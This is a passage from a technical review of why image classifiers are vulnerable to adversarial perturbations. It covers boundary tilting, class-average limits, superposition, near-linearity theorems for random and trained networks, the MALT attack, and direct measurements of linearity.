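They also trained a linear SVM that no small perturbation can fool. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained SVM ignored the noise and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the right half mid-grey, which changes 5,000 pixels by about 0.5 each. A person would also be unsure how to classify the result. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.25, which is enough to fool softmax regression on 99.9% of MNIST digits, changes none of this SVM's classifications.

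Both examples are consistent with the arithmetic of the linear argument, in which a perturbation of size ε changes the score by up to εmn. Whether that change causes a misclassification depends on the gap between the score and the decision threshold. In the black-and-white images, all the informative pixels push the score in the same direction, so the gap is large. In most photographs, many positive and negative contributions cancel, which leaves a smaller gap, while an attacker can still make every pixel's change push the score in the same direction. Adding pixels therefore helps the attacker only if the gap grows more slowly than the maximum change. Interpolated pixels mostly repeat existing information, so they leave the ratio of the two almost unchanged.

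Tanay and Griffin thus refute the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough to cause the problem, but not the claim that small aligned changes cause the errors that do occur. Their result also may not apply to deep networks. In the resizing experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the mean squared change needed to fool deep networks fell at least about 6-fold, while in the SVM test it fell by only about 11%. One possible reason is that the larger photographs contained real detail that the smaller ones lacked.

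Tanay and Griffin also question whether linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbations that fooled linear classifiers on MNIST were easy to see and resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looked like fine noise and was dozens of times smaller per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people can still read the altered digits easily. This is a good reason to count the classifiers' mistakes as real errors, but it does not explain why the perturbations differ so much in size.

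### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, varying a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly vary has little effect on accuracy but can bring the boundary very close to the data.

Suppose one class lies at (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), so the second input is always zero. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) has its boundary at an L2 distance of 1 from both points. A classifier with weights (1, 10) gives both points the same scores, because the second weight multiplies zero, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away from them. A perturbation slightly longer than that, mostly in the second input, causes an error.

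Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle δ between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average images of the two classes. If the classifier makes no errors and the classes are equally common, the average L2 distance from an image to the boundary is

(D/2) · cos δ,

where D is the distance between the two class averages. The distance is greatest when δ is zero and shrinks towards zero as δ approaches 90°.

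Tilting the boundary by a large angle can have almost no effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin calculated an example in which the data's variance in one direction is a millionth of its variance in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it brings the class averages about six times closer to the boundary.

Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise and trained two SVMs. One used regularisation, a penalty that discourages a classifier from fitting every training example, and its angle was about 3°. The other, trained without the penalty, fitted all the noise images and reached an angle of 87°. It was fooled by barely visible, fine-grained perturbations much like those that fool GoogLeNet. With the 3s and 7s, weakening the penalty in stages raised the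 angle from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate angle.

They therefore suggest that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same overfitting, but the evidence for this is weak. The penalty helped only when the SVM worked directly on pixel values. After whitening, a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, the angle was about 90° even with the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported that dropout and model averaging, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not greatly reduce neural networks' vulnerability.

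Boundary tilting is also compatible with the linear view's prediction that errors persist as a perturbation grows, because a tilted boundary is still flat. The tilt explains why the boundary is close to the data, and the linearity assumption describes how the logits change as an input moves toward the boundary.

### A limit set by the class averages

Fawzi and colleagues proved a limit on how robust any linear classifier can be. Suppose there are two equally common classes and the classifier has no constant term. Let R be its error rate and M an upper bound on the L2 norm of the images. The average L2 distance to the boundary is then at most

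D/2 + 2MR.

When R is zero, this matches Tanay and Griffin's formula, because cos δ is never more than 1. The distance between the class averages therefore sets the maximum robustness of an error-free linear classifier, and the tilt of the boundary determines how far below that maximum the classifier falls. The second term accounts for inaccurate classifiers, which can be robust by giving nearly every image the same label.

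This limit can be very low for photographs. Objects vary so much in position and shape that the average images of two classes may look nearly the same, even though individual images are easy to tell apart. An accurate linear classifier must then have a boundary close to the data.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. They slightly brightened every pixel in the vertical class and darkened every pixel in the horizontal class by the same amount. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, but it relies on brightness, not on the line's direction. For a two-by-two-pixel image with a brightness shift of 0.05, an L2 perturbation of 0.1 is enough to reach the boundary. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the line's direction and requires a perturbation of about 0.71.

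They then compared SVMs on two real tasks, telling 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to an L2 norm of 1. "Distance" in the table is the average L2 perturbation that their search needed to change the label.

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
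| Quadratic | 1% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15% | 0.04 |
| Narrow radial basis | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The nearest image of the opposite class was much further away, at an average of 0.72 for digits and 0.39 for photographs.

Fawzi and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to classifiers that are not flexible enough for the task. This partly supports the linear view, since linearity makes a classifier inflexible, and the nonlinear SVMs were more robust on digits. On photographs, however, the trained quadratic SVM was no more robust than the linear one, even though the theoretical limit on robustness, with no allowance for errors, was 0.87 for a quadratic classifier and 0.06 for a linear one.

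### Weight decay and confidence

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tried to vary linearity directly. They trained several MNIST networks with the same design but different amounts of weight decay, which keeps weights small. They treated smaller weights as a sign of weaker linearity and attacked each network with FGSM at a range of perturbation sizes.

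The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as ε grew, so no amount of weight decay was consistently best. The average confidence curves, however, were clearly separated. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity helps explain why networks are so confident in their errors, but that the accuracy results could not show that it causes the errors.

Weight decay is a poor test of linearity, however, because shrinking a network's weights does not necessarily make its response more curved. If weight decay only halved every logit, the boundary would not move, so accuracy at each ε would stay the same while confidence fell. The linear view therefore also predicts that weight size can affect confidence more than it affects the number of errors. In practice, weight decay also changes what a network learns, which may be why the accuracy curves crossed instead of coinciding.

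### Different weaknesses at different budgets

Small and large perturbations may exploit different weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can alter. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish perturbations that alter such features from what they call adversarial bugs, which exploit a quirk of one trained network.

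To tell them apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation alters a feature that the copies also use, it should change their predictions too. For an original image x and its adversarial version x′, the measure is

JSΔ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

Here f̃ is the average of the copies' output probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ is the average JS distance between ordinary images of the original class and the attacker's target class. A value near 0 indicates a quirk of the attacked network, while a value near 1 means the copies' predictions changed about as much as they would between real images of the two classes.

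Crawford and colleagues tested the idea behind the measure by training new networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's target class. These networks classified 62.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained useful information about the classes. When the researchers designed the perturbations not to affect the copies, accuracy fell to 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

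They then attacked ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, using 100 steps of PGD towards a chosen wrong class. The last column gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples with a JSΔ below 0.10.

| L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy | Successes with JSΔ below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

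They found a similar pattern with ResNet18, a smaller network, on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the change came at larger budgets. The percentage was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% at 32/255.

An attacker could still exploit model-specific weaknesses at larger budgets, even though the percentages fall. They fall because PGD returns only one result, which at larger budgets usually alters shared features. The number of model-specific errors even rises at first, from roughly a fifth of all test images at 1/255 to more than a third at 3/255, because the attack succeeds far more often.

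Some of these errors resemble the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. Crawford and colleagues applied changes such as flips, crops and small rotations to images with perturbations designed not to affect the copies, and about 86% of the images returned to their correct label. Ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept the wrong label about 95% of the time. The loss also changed more sharply around the model-specific examples. But the researchers measured this change in random directions and did not enlarge the perturbations, so it remains unknown whether these examples stay misclassified as the perturbation grows in a fixed direction.

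They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. At 1/255, it reduced the percentage of successful attacks with a low JSΔ from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L-infinity perturbation needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. A defence can therefore remove many model-specific errors and still leave a network vulnerable to slightly larger perturbations.

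The linear view explains the errors at larger budgets better than those at smaller ones. If networks learn similar weights from the same data, a perturbation that fools one should affect the others, as happened at 8/255. Similar weights cannot explain errors that affect only one network, but those errors don't rule out a nearly linear response, because each network's boundary could be almost flat near an image but tilted in a different direction. The measure also assumes that the copies learn similar boundaries, and Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some network designs and datasets.

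### Features that share directions

Another explanation is superposition, in which a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions by assigning them directions that are not at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This interference is usually small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features in a combination that ordinary images never produce.

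Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the packing. For ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The autoencoder worked better on robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

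Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, claim more narrowly that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They trained a network that used only linear operations to compress its input into fewer dimensions than there were classes and then compute the logits. They calculated from its weights which L2 perturbation would most increase one class's logit relative to another's, and measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between this perturbation and the one PGD found. The similarity averaged 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

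This result fits the linear view. Two linear operations in a row are equivalent to one, so the network is a linear classifier, and the best L2 perturbation follows the difference between two classes' weights. Superposition could explain why the weights make an attack possible, since the classes have to share directions. The evidence is weaker for ordinary deep networks. Arora et al. (2026) caution in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause, and that untested factors could affect the indirect measurements.

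## The view that linearity holds only over short distances

A network may respond almost linearly to small perturbations and very nonlinearly to large ones. The linear explanation could then be right about the distance from an image to its closest adversarial examples but wrong about anything much further away. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, use this idea to reconcile two rival explanations of adversarial examples, local linearity and a highly nonlinear landscape. The view explains why a single gradient step often causes an error, but it does not imply that the error persists as the perturbation grows.

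### Three scales around an input

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proposed this idea in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. They consider inputs whose L2 norm is √d, where d is the number of input values, so the root-mean-square input value is 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4.

A perturbation is macroscopic if its L2 norm is comparable to √d or larger, which makes it at least roughly as large as the input. It is mesoscopic if its norm is much smaller than √d, and microscopic if its norm is much smaller than 1. "Much smaller" has a precise meaning only as d grows. For example, a perturbation whose norm stays at 2 is mesoscopic because 2/√d shrinks towards zero.

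Melamed and colleagues define the microscopic scale differently. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), it covers perturbations too small to switch any unit on or off, so the network is exactly linear at this scale. They use "mesoscopic" for the typical distance between an input and its nearest adversarial example.

### Why one gradient step fools a random network

Bubeck and colleagues study an untrained network with one hidden layer of k units:

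f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_j ψ(w_j·x).

Each entry of the weight vector w_j is a random draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. ψ is the activation function, each a_j is +1 or −1 at random, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Because the network is untrained, neither class is correct, so an adversarial example here is an input near x with a different predicted class.

The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability.

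- The output has a typical size of about 1, whatever the values of d and k. Each w_j·x has variance 1, because the squared length of x is d and each weight has variance 1/d. The random signs a_j make the sum over k units grow only like √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels that growth.
- The norm of the gradient is also of constant size, for similar reasons.
- The gradient changes little over mesoscopic distances. For a smooth ψ, moving a distance r changes it by at most about r/√d, apart from logarithmic factors.

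If the gradient stayed exactly constant, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ would bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one would flip its sign. As the input dimension d grows, |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖ stay of constant order, so the step length does too. The input's norm grows like √d, so the perturbation shrinks relative to the input.

Bubeck and colleagues bound the error that a changing gradient introduces into the linear forecast. If the predicted change in output is η, the error is at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. Their proof uses a step for which η is at least ten times the output in magnitude and the gradient changes by at most a tenth. The output then moves by at least 0.9|η|, more than enough to reverse its sign.

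A ReLU's slope jumps when the unit switches on or off, so Bubeck and colleagues treat ReLUs separately and bound the number of units that switch. They also handle microscopic distances separately, because a tiny movement across a switching point can change the gradient abruptly.

For a very wide ReLU network with d = 3,072, f(x) is approximately normal with variance 1/2, and the gradient norm is about 0.71. The forecast distance to the decision boundary is less than 0.67 for half of random networks and less than 1.96 for 95% of them. A perturbation of 1.96 is 3.5% of the input's norm. If the original image had a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, this is a root-mean-square change of 4.5/255 per pixel.

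The error of the linear forecast in this network can also be calculated from θ, the angle between x and the perturbed input. The perturbation switches a fraction θ/π of the hidden units on or off. A gradient step is almost perpendicular to x, so tan θ is about the step length divided by √d, the norm of x. A unit that was on at x contributes to the forecast change only if it is still on after the step, so the actual change in output is smaller than the forecast change by the same fraction, θ/π. The table gives this shortfall for gradient steps with the same L2 norm as a uniform change to every pixel of that image. The L2 norms are doubled because rescaling the image to norm √d doubles every pixel value.

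| Change to every pixel | L2 norm after rescaling | Percentage of √d | Shortfall from linear forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.43 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 8/255 | 3.5 | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| 32/255 | 13.9 | 25% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 55.4 | 100% | 25% |

Even a step of unlimited length would lose only about half the forecast change, because θ would approach a right angle. So once a gradient step has flipped this network's prediction, a longer step in the same direction does not flip it back. Bubeck and colleagues note that the macroscopic landscape might be very complicated, but nonlinearity at that scale allows a return to the original label without guaranteeing it.

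Their theorem for smooth activations requires the width k to grow more slowly than exponentially in d. For ReLUs, k must also exceed d by a logarithmic factor. In experiments on 100 random networks with 100 inputs each, they searched for the smallest gradient step that changed the prediction. With one hidden layer, every search succeeded once d and k were both above about 50, and the required step size hardly depended on either. The same held for networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed larger d and k before every search succeeded.

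In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved a similar result for any fixed number of layers, again by showing that the networks are very close to linear. They also showed that the result requires some limit on depth, because certain very deep random networks compute an almost constant function, so perturbations can change few of their predictions.

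### Common is not the same as easy to find

Bubeck and colleagues left open whether exponentially wide networks would behave differently. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they do not. Their result has no upper limit on width and covers networks with several layers. It also allows activation functions much less regular than a ReLU, so the near-linearity is not just a result of using a smooth activation function.

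Montanari and Wu also prove a weaker form of linearity than the earlier papers did. They show only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient direction, which is enough for the attack, whereas Bubeck and colleagues showed that the gradient is nearly constant throughout a neighbourhood of x. The gradient direction depends on the same random weights as the output, which complicates the proof, so Montanari and Wu split each weight vector into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. In a network with one hidden layer, the slopes of the hidden units at x depend only on the part along x. The perpendicular part is independent of those slopes, so they can treat it as freshly drawn.

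The scale of the input still matters. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation function that is zero for every input below 1. If the norm of x is much smaller than √d, every hidden unit receives an input close to zero, so small perturbations do not change the output.

Another explanation uses isoperimetry, the relation between the size of a region and the size of its boundary. On a high-dimensional sphere, any region that covers half the surface lies close to nearly all of the other half. Points are furthest from the boundary when it is an equator, but even then, on a sphere of radius 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions, 95% of points lie within 1.96 of it. Any classifier that splits the sphere equally between two labels therefore has an adversarial example near almost every point.

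Montanari and Wu accept that the isoperimetric argument explains why adversarial examples are so common, but not why FGSM finds them so easily. The argument proves that a nearby point with the other label exists but doesn't give the direction to it. Guessing the direction won't work, because a random step of length 1.96 typically moves a point only about 0.035 towards or away from a given equator. Near-linearity explains why FGSM succeeds, because the gradient at the starting point still points the right way at the end of the step.

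*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses isoperimetry alone to prove that adversarial examples exist. One of its theorems requires only that the first layer be random and convolutional (applying the same weights at every position in an image) and that every activation function be odd, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. The later layers can have any weights, so the network need not be close to linear even over short distances. The proof does not show how to find the adversarial example.

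In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) do provide a method, but under stricter conditions. They fix the number of layers, limit how much the width can grow from one layer to the next, and require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. They prove that, under these conditions, a single gradient step of constant length changes the prediction with probability at least 95%.

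In a simplified version of their argument, the input moves continuously against the gradient instead of taking one step. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient norm at x is at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient norm therefore stays at least 2C/3 over that distance, so moving that far lowers the output by at least 4a/3. Since the output started at a or less, it becomes negative.

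Even the isoperimetric account of why adversarial examples are common is in doubt for photographs, because it assumes that images are spread widely across the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained every image of a class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of input values grew, although the exact rates are uncertain because the estimates relied on many altered copies of each image. When they put their estimates into a published isoperimetric bound, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example was negative, which made the bound uninformative. Real networks nevertheless became easier to fool at higher resolutions.

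### From random networks to trained ones

A property of random networks may not hold after training, because training changes the weights. But in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) identified a case where part of a trained network stays random.

They assume that every training input lies in a flat subspace P with fewer than d dimensions. Gradient descent updates a first-layer weight vector by adding multiples of these inputs, so the part of the vector perpendicular to P keeps its random starting value. A perturbation perpendicular to P acts on this untrained part. In the earlier example with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the second input is always zero, so training would never change the second weight.

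The assumption is only approximately true of photographs. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 possible directions account for 95% of the variance. The remaining variance still affects the weights during training, so no large group of weights stays exactly at its starting values.

The 2023 paper proves that ReLU networks with a very narrow hidden layer have small adversarial perturbations in the perpendicular directions. With 2,856 perpendicular directions, the theorem covers only networks with at most eight hidden units. The paper also shows that smaller starting weights or a sufficiently strong L2 penalty can make the network more robust in these directions.

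In 2024, Melamed and colleagues proved that such networks are nearly linear in the perpendicular directions, this time without requiring a narrow hidden layer. Their network is

N(x) = Σ u_i σ(w_i·x),

with m hidden units and one output. Training adjusts the first-layer weights w_i and leaves the second-layer weights u_i fixed. The activation function σ must be smooth and have a slope of at least β > 0 everywhere, like a smoothed version of a leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs. L limits how fast this slope can change.

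Let ℓ be the dimension of P, and let Π pick out the part of a vector perpendicular to P. Theorem 4.1 limits how much the perpendicular part of the gradient can change. With probability at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, every x in P and every perturbation v perpendicular to P with norm at most R satisfy

‖Π(∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v))‖ ≤ 20LR · (√(ln(m/δ)/(d − ℓ)) + ln(1/δ)/m).

Theorem 4.2 shows that the perpendicular part of the gradient is not small to begin with:

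‖Π∇N(x)‖ ≥ β · √(1 − 2√(ln(1/δ)/d)).

Corollary 4.3 combines the two for large d. It assumes that β stays above a fixed positive value, that d − ℓ remains a fixed share of d or more, and that m grows at least as fast as d − ℓ. If R is also much smaller than √(d − ℓ), then

‖Π(∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v))‖ = o(‖Π∇N(x)‖),

which means that the change in the gradient becomes negligible compared with the gradient itself.

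These bounds are too loose to guarantee near-linearity at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With ℓ = 216, m = 3,072, L = 1, δ = 0.05 and a perturbation of norm 1, Theorem 4.1 allows the gradient to change by as much as 1.26, while Theorem 4.2 guarantees only that the gradient norm is at least 0.97β, where β is less than 1 for a smoothed leaky ReLU. The network may be much closer to linear than these theorems prove.

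The theorems are also restricted to perpendicular directions. A perpendicular perturbation moves an image away from all the training data without bringing it closer to any other class, so a change of label is clearly a mistake. Attacks such as PGD can also move the image within P, where training has changed the weights and the theorems do not apply.

These theorems are also hard to extend to deep networks, because training adjusts every layer and the inputs to later layers change as earlier layers learn. The theorems exclude ordinary ReLUs even with one hidden layer, because the number of units that switch on or off depends on how training has aligned their weights with the data. None of the theorems therefore shows that a deep network trained on photographs is nearly linear as far as its closest adversarial examples.

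Other proofs about trained networks also apply only under narrow conditions. Vardi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can lead two-layer ReLU networks to non-robust solutions. Montanari and Wu note that this result applies only when the number of training examples is at most the square root of the input dimension, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analyse a network with two ReLUs trained on two points, at −1 and 1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of training steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Slow convergence can therefore leave the boundary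 too close to the data even when the eventual solution is robust, whether or not the network is nearly linear.

### Choosing target classes by distance

Melamed and colleagues also used the idea of near-linearity to design an attack called MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting). A targeted attack is meant to push an image into one chosen wrong class. Trying all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take too long, so an attacker has to pick a few. AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.

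In a linear classifier, the L2 distance to a rival class is the logit gap divided by the norm of the gradient difference, so the nearest class need not have a high logit. For example, a class with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of norm 1 is at a distance of 2. A class with a gap of 6 and a norm of 4 has a lower logit but is closer, at a distance of 1.5.

MALT calculates this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted APGD against the nine with the smallest ratios. DeepFool recalculates the same ratio after every step, but MALT calculates it only once, at the original image. MALT's ranking is therefore useful only if the order of the distances stays roughly the same along the attack's path. In two examples that AutoAttack missed, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

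Melamed and colleagues compared the attacks on nine networks designed to be robust, with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more for eight of the nine networks. On Swin-L, an ImageNet classifier, MALT left a robust accuracy of 59.84%, compared with 59.90% for AutoAttack, a difference of three images out of 5,000. The largest difference on CIFAR-100 was 0.07 percentage points, or seven images out of 10,000. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the researchers ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 network and kept the best result.

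The gain in speed was much larger, with MALT running about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times faster on CIFAR-100. An image that resists every attack requires about 1,900 passes through the network with MALT and 9,727 with AutoAttack. Most of the saving comes from leaving out two of AutoAttack's components: the gradient-free Square Attack (5,000 passes) and the gradient-based FAB (2,727 passes). Because MALT chose its targets better, it could drop both and still succeed on every image where AutoAttack did.

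MALT's success is indirect evidence for near-linearity, because a method can rank classes well without predicting their distances accurately. The logits could curve considerably without changing which classes are closest. Melamed and colleagues derived the ratio for L2 perturbations but tested it under L-infinity budgets, for which the linear formula would use the L1 norm of the gradient difference. All nine networks were built to resist attacks, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. The researchers also measured gradients directly and found that they changed very little along random steps but noticeably more along adversarial ones.

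## How straight the path to an adversarial example is

Direct measurements of linearity appear to contradict one another. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) conclude that the linearity assumption is false, while Melamed and colleagues find that networks are almost linear out to the distance of their adversarial examples. The two groups disagree partly because they measured different quantities, and so mean different things by "linear".

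### Four things that can be straight

Researchers have tested for linearity in four main ways:

- **Linear pieces:** a ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off. Researchers count how many linear pieces the straight path from an image to its adversarial example crosses.
- **Gradient:** they compare the whole gradient vector at points along the path with the gradient at the original image.
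- **Margin or logits:** they record the network's scores along the path and compare them with a straight line.
- **Boundary curvature:** they measure how sharply the decision boundary bends near the image.

Only the margin determines whether the network makes an error. For an image x and a perturbation η, the margin at the end of the path is

m(x + η) = m(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tη)·η dt.

A linear forecast uses the starting gradient ∇m(x) all the way along, so its error is

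∫₀¹ (∇m(x + tη) − ∇m(x))·η dt.

If the whole gradient hardly changes, the margin must be nearly linear. But the margin can also stay linear when the gradient changes greatly, because changes at right angles to η do not affect the gradient's dot product with η.

A network with two inputs, a and b, shows how. Let its margin be

m(a, b) = 1 − a + 1.5·max(0, a + b − 0.5) − 1.5·max(0, a − b − 0.5),

and let the image be (0, 0), where the margin is 1 and the gradient is (−1, 0). An attacker who steps against this gradient raises a and leaves b at 0. The last two terms then always cancel, so the margin is exactly 1 − a and reaches zero at a = 1. But both hidden units switch on at a = 0.5, and the gradient jumps from (−1, 0) to (−1, 3). The gradient has changed by 300% of its original length, and the margin has not deviated from its line at all.

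The change still matters to an attacker who recalculates the gradient, because lowering b now lowers the margin too. The closest error is near (0.51, −0.31), at an L2 distance of 0.6 instead of 1. So a one-step attack can follow a perfectly straight path to an error while an attack with many steps finds a much closer one. The boundary is also flat where the straight path meets it, but it is tilted, so the path crosses it at a slant.

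### Counting the pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds exactly where a network's linear pieces begin and end along a line. Between two images, the input to each first-layer unit changes at a constant rate, so it can pass through zero at most once. If the input is q at one end and r at the other, any crossing is at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The method sorts these crossing points to divide the line into pieces on which the first layer is linear, then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each piece. Most units never switch along a given line, so the method often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

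They applied it to lines between test images and FGSM versions that the network misclassified. Each line crossed many linear pieces, so the image and its adversarial example did not lie on the same one. It usually crossed more pieces than a line to a random perturbation of the same size. The table gives the median ratio between the two counts per unit of distance. DiffAI is a training method designed to make a network's robustness provable.

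| Training | MNIST: FGSM/random | CIFAR-10: FGSM/random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

The difference is clearer for photographs than for digits. With ordinary training on MNIST, about a quarter of the ratios were 0.99 or lower, so for those digits the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one. On CIFAR-10, three quarters of the ratios were at least 1.60.

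These counts refute the claim that an image and its adversarial example share a linear piece, but the linear explanation does not require them to. FGSM works if the slope stays roughly constant, and neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge this.

Another of their experiments suggests that many of the bends matter little over a long path. Lines from CIFAR-10 images to an all-black image crossed an average of about 2,600 pieces in the smallest of three networks and 14,000 in the largest. Yet gradients at an average of about 92 evenly spaced points in the smallest network and 223 in the largest were enough to estimate the effect of the gradient over the whole line to within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 points. Either the slopes of neighbouring pieces are similar or their differences largely cancel.

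### How far the gradient turns

Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore ran a less strict test, comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient on every piece along the FGSM line, weighted by the piece's length. The average error was more than 250%, which they regard as further evidence against the linear explanation.

That figure is hard to translate into an effect on the margin. In the two-input network, a change of 300% had no effect along the path. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the gradient can turn in far more directions without affecting the slope along the path. If the change pointed in a random direction, only about 1/55 of its length would typically lie along the path, and a 250% change would alter the slope there by about 4.5% of the original gradient's length. Real changes are not random, so their effect could be much larger. A few images with starting gradients close to zero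 can also dominate an average of percentages.

Melamed and colleagues used a similar measure,

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network and v is the displacement from the image. They divided each path into 100 equal steps and calculated both α and the change in the gradient from one step to the next. They tested two networks designed to resist attacks: Swin-L on ImageNet, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, with a limit of 8/255.

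Along random paths, both quantities stayed very small. Along adversarial paths, the gradient changed very little at each step, but the small changes accumulated, so α was larger. The networks therefore curved gradually.

The difference between the two kinds of path may be greater than it looks. Every entry of a random perturbation had the maximum size ε. For the adversarial path, the researchers scaled the gradient until its largest entry was ε, which leaves most entries much smaller. If the gradient's entries were roughly normally distributed, the adversarial path would have been about a quarter as long in L2. The gradient would then have changed more along the adversarial path, despite the much shorter distance.

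Average α was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet images are much larger. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, since a larger input should not increase α. But their definition of near-linearity requires α to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Average α did not shrink here, even though the ImageNet perturbations were half as large per pixel. The two networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of input size.

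### How closely the scores follow a line

In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) tested the scores of three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of the network's top five, then varied the size of that perturbation.

Average error rose with perturbation size on all three networks, as the linear view predicts. With perturbations that were at most slightly visible, top-five accuracy fell to between 10% and 20%. But other views can predict the same rise in error, and Luo and colleagues note that large perturbations start to cover the object, which would cause errors in almost any classifier.

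They then checked whether the correct class's logit f satisfies

f(x + η) = f(x) + f(η).

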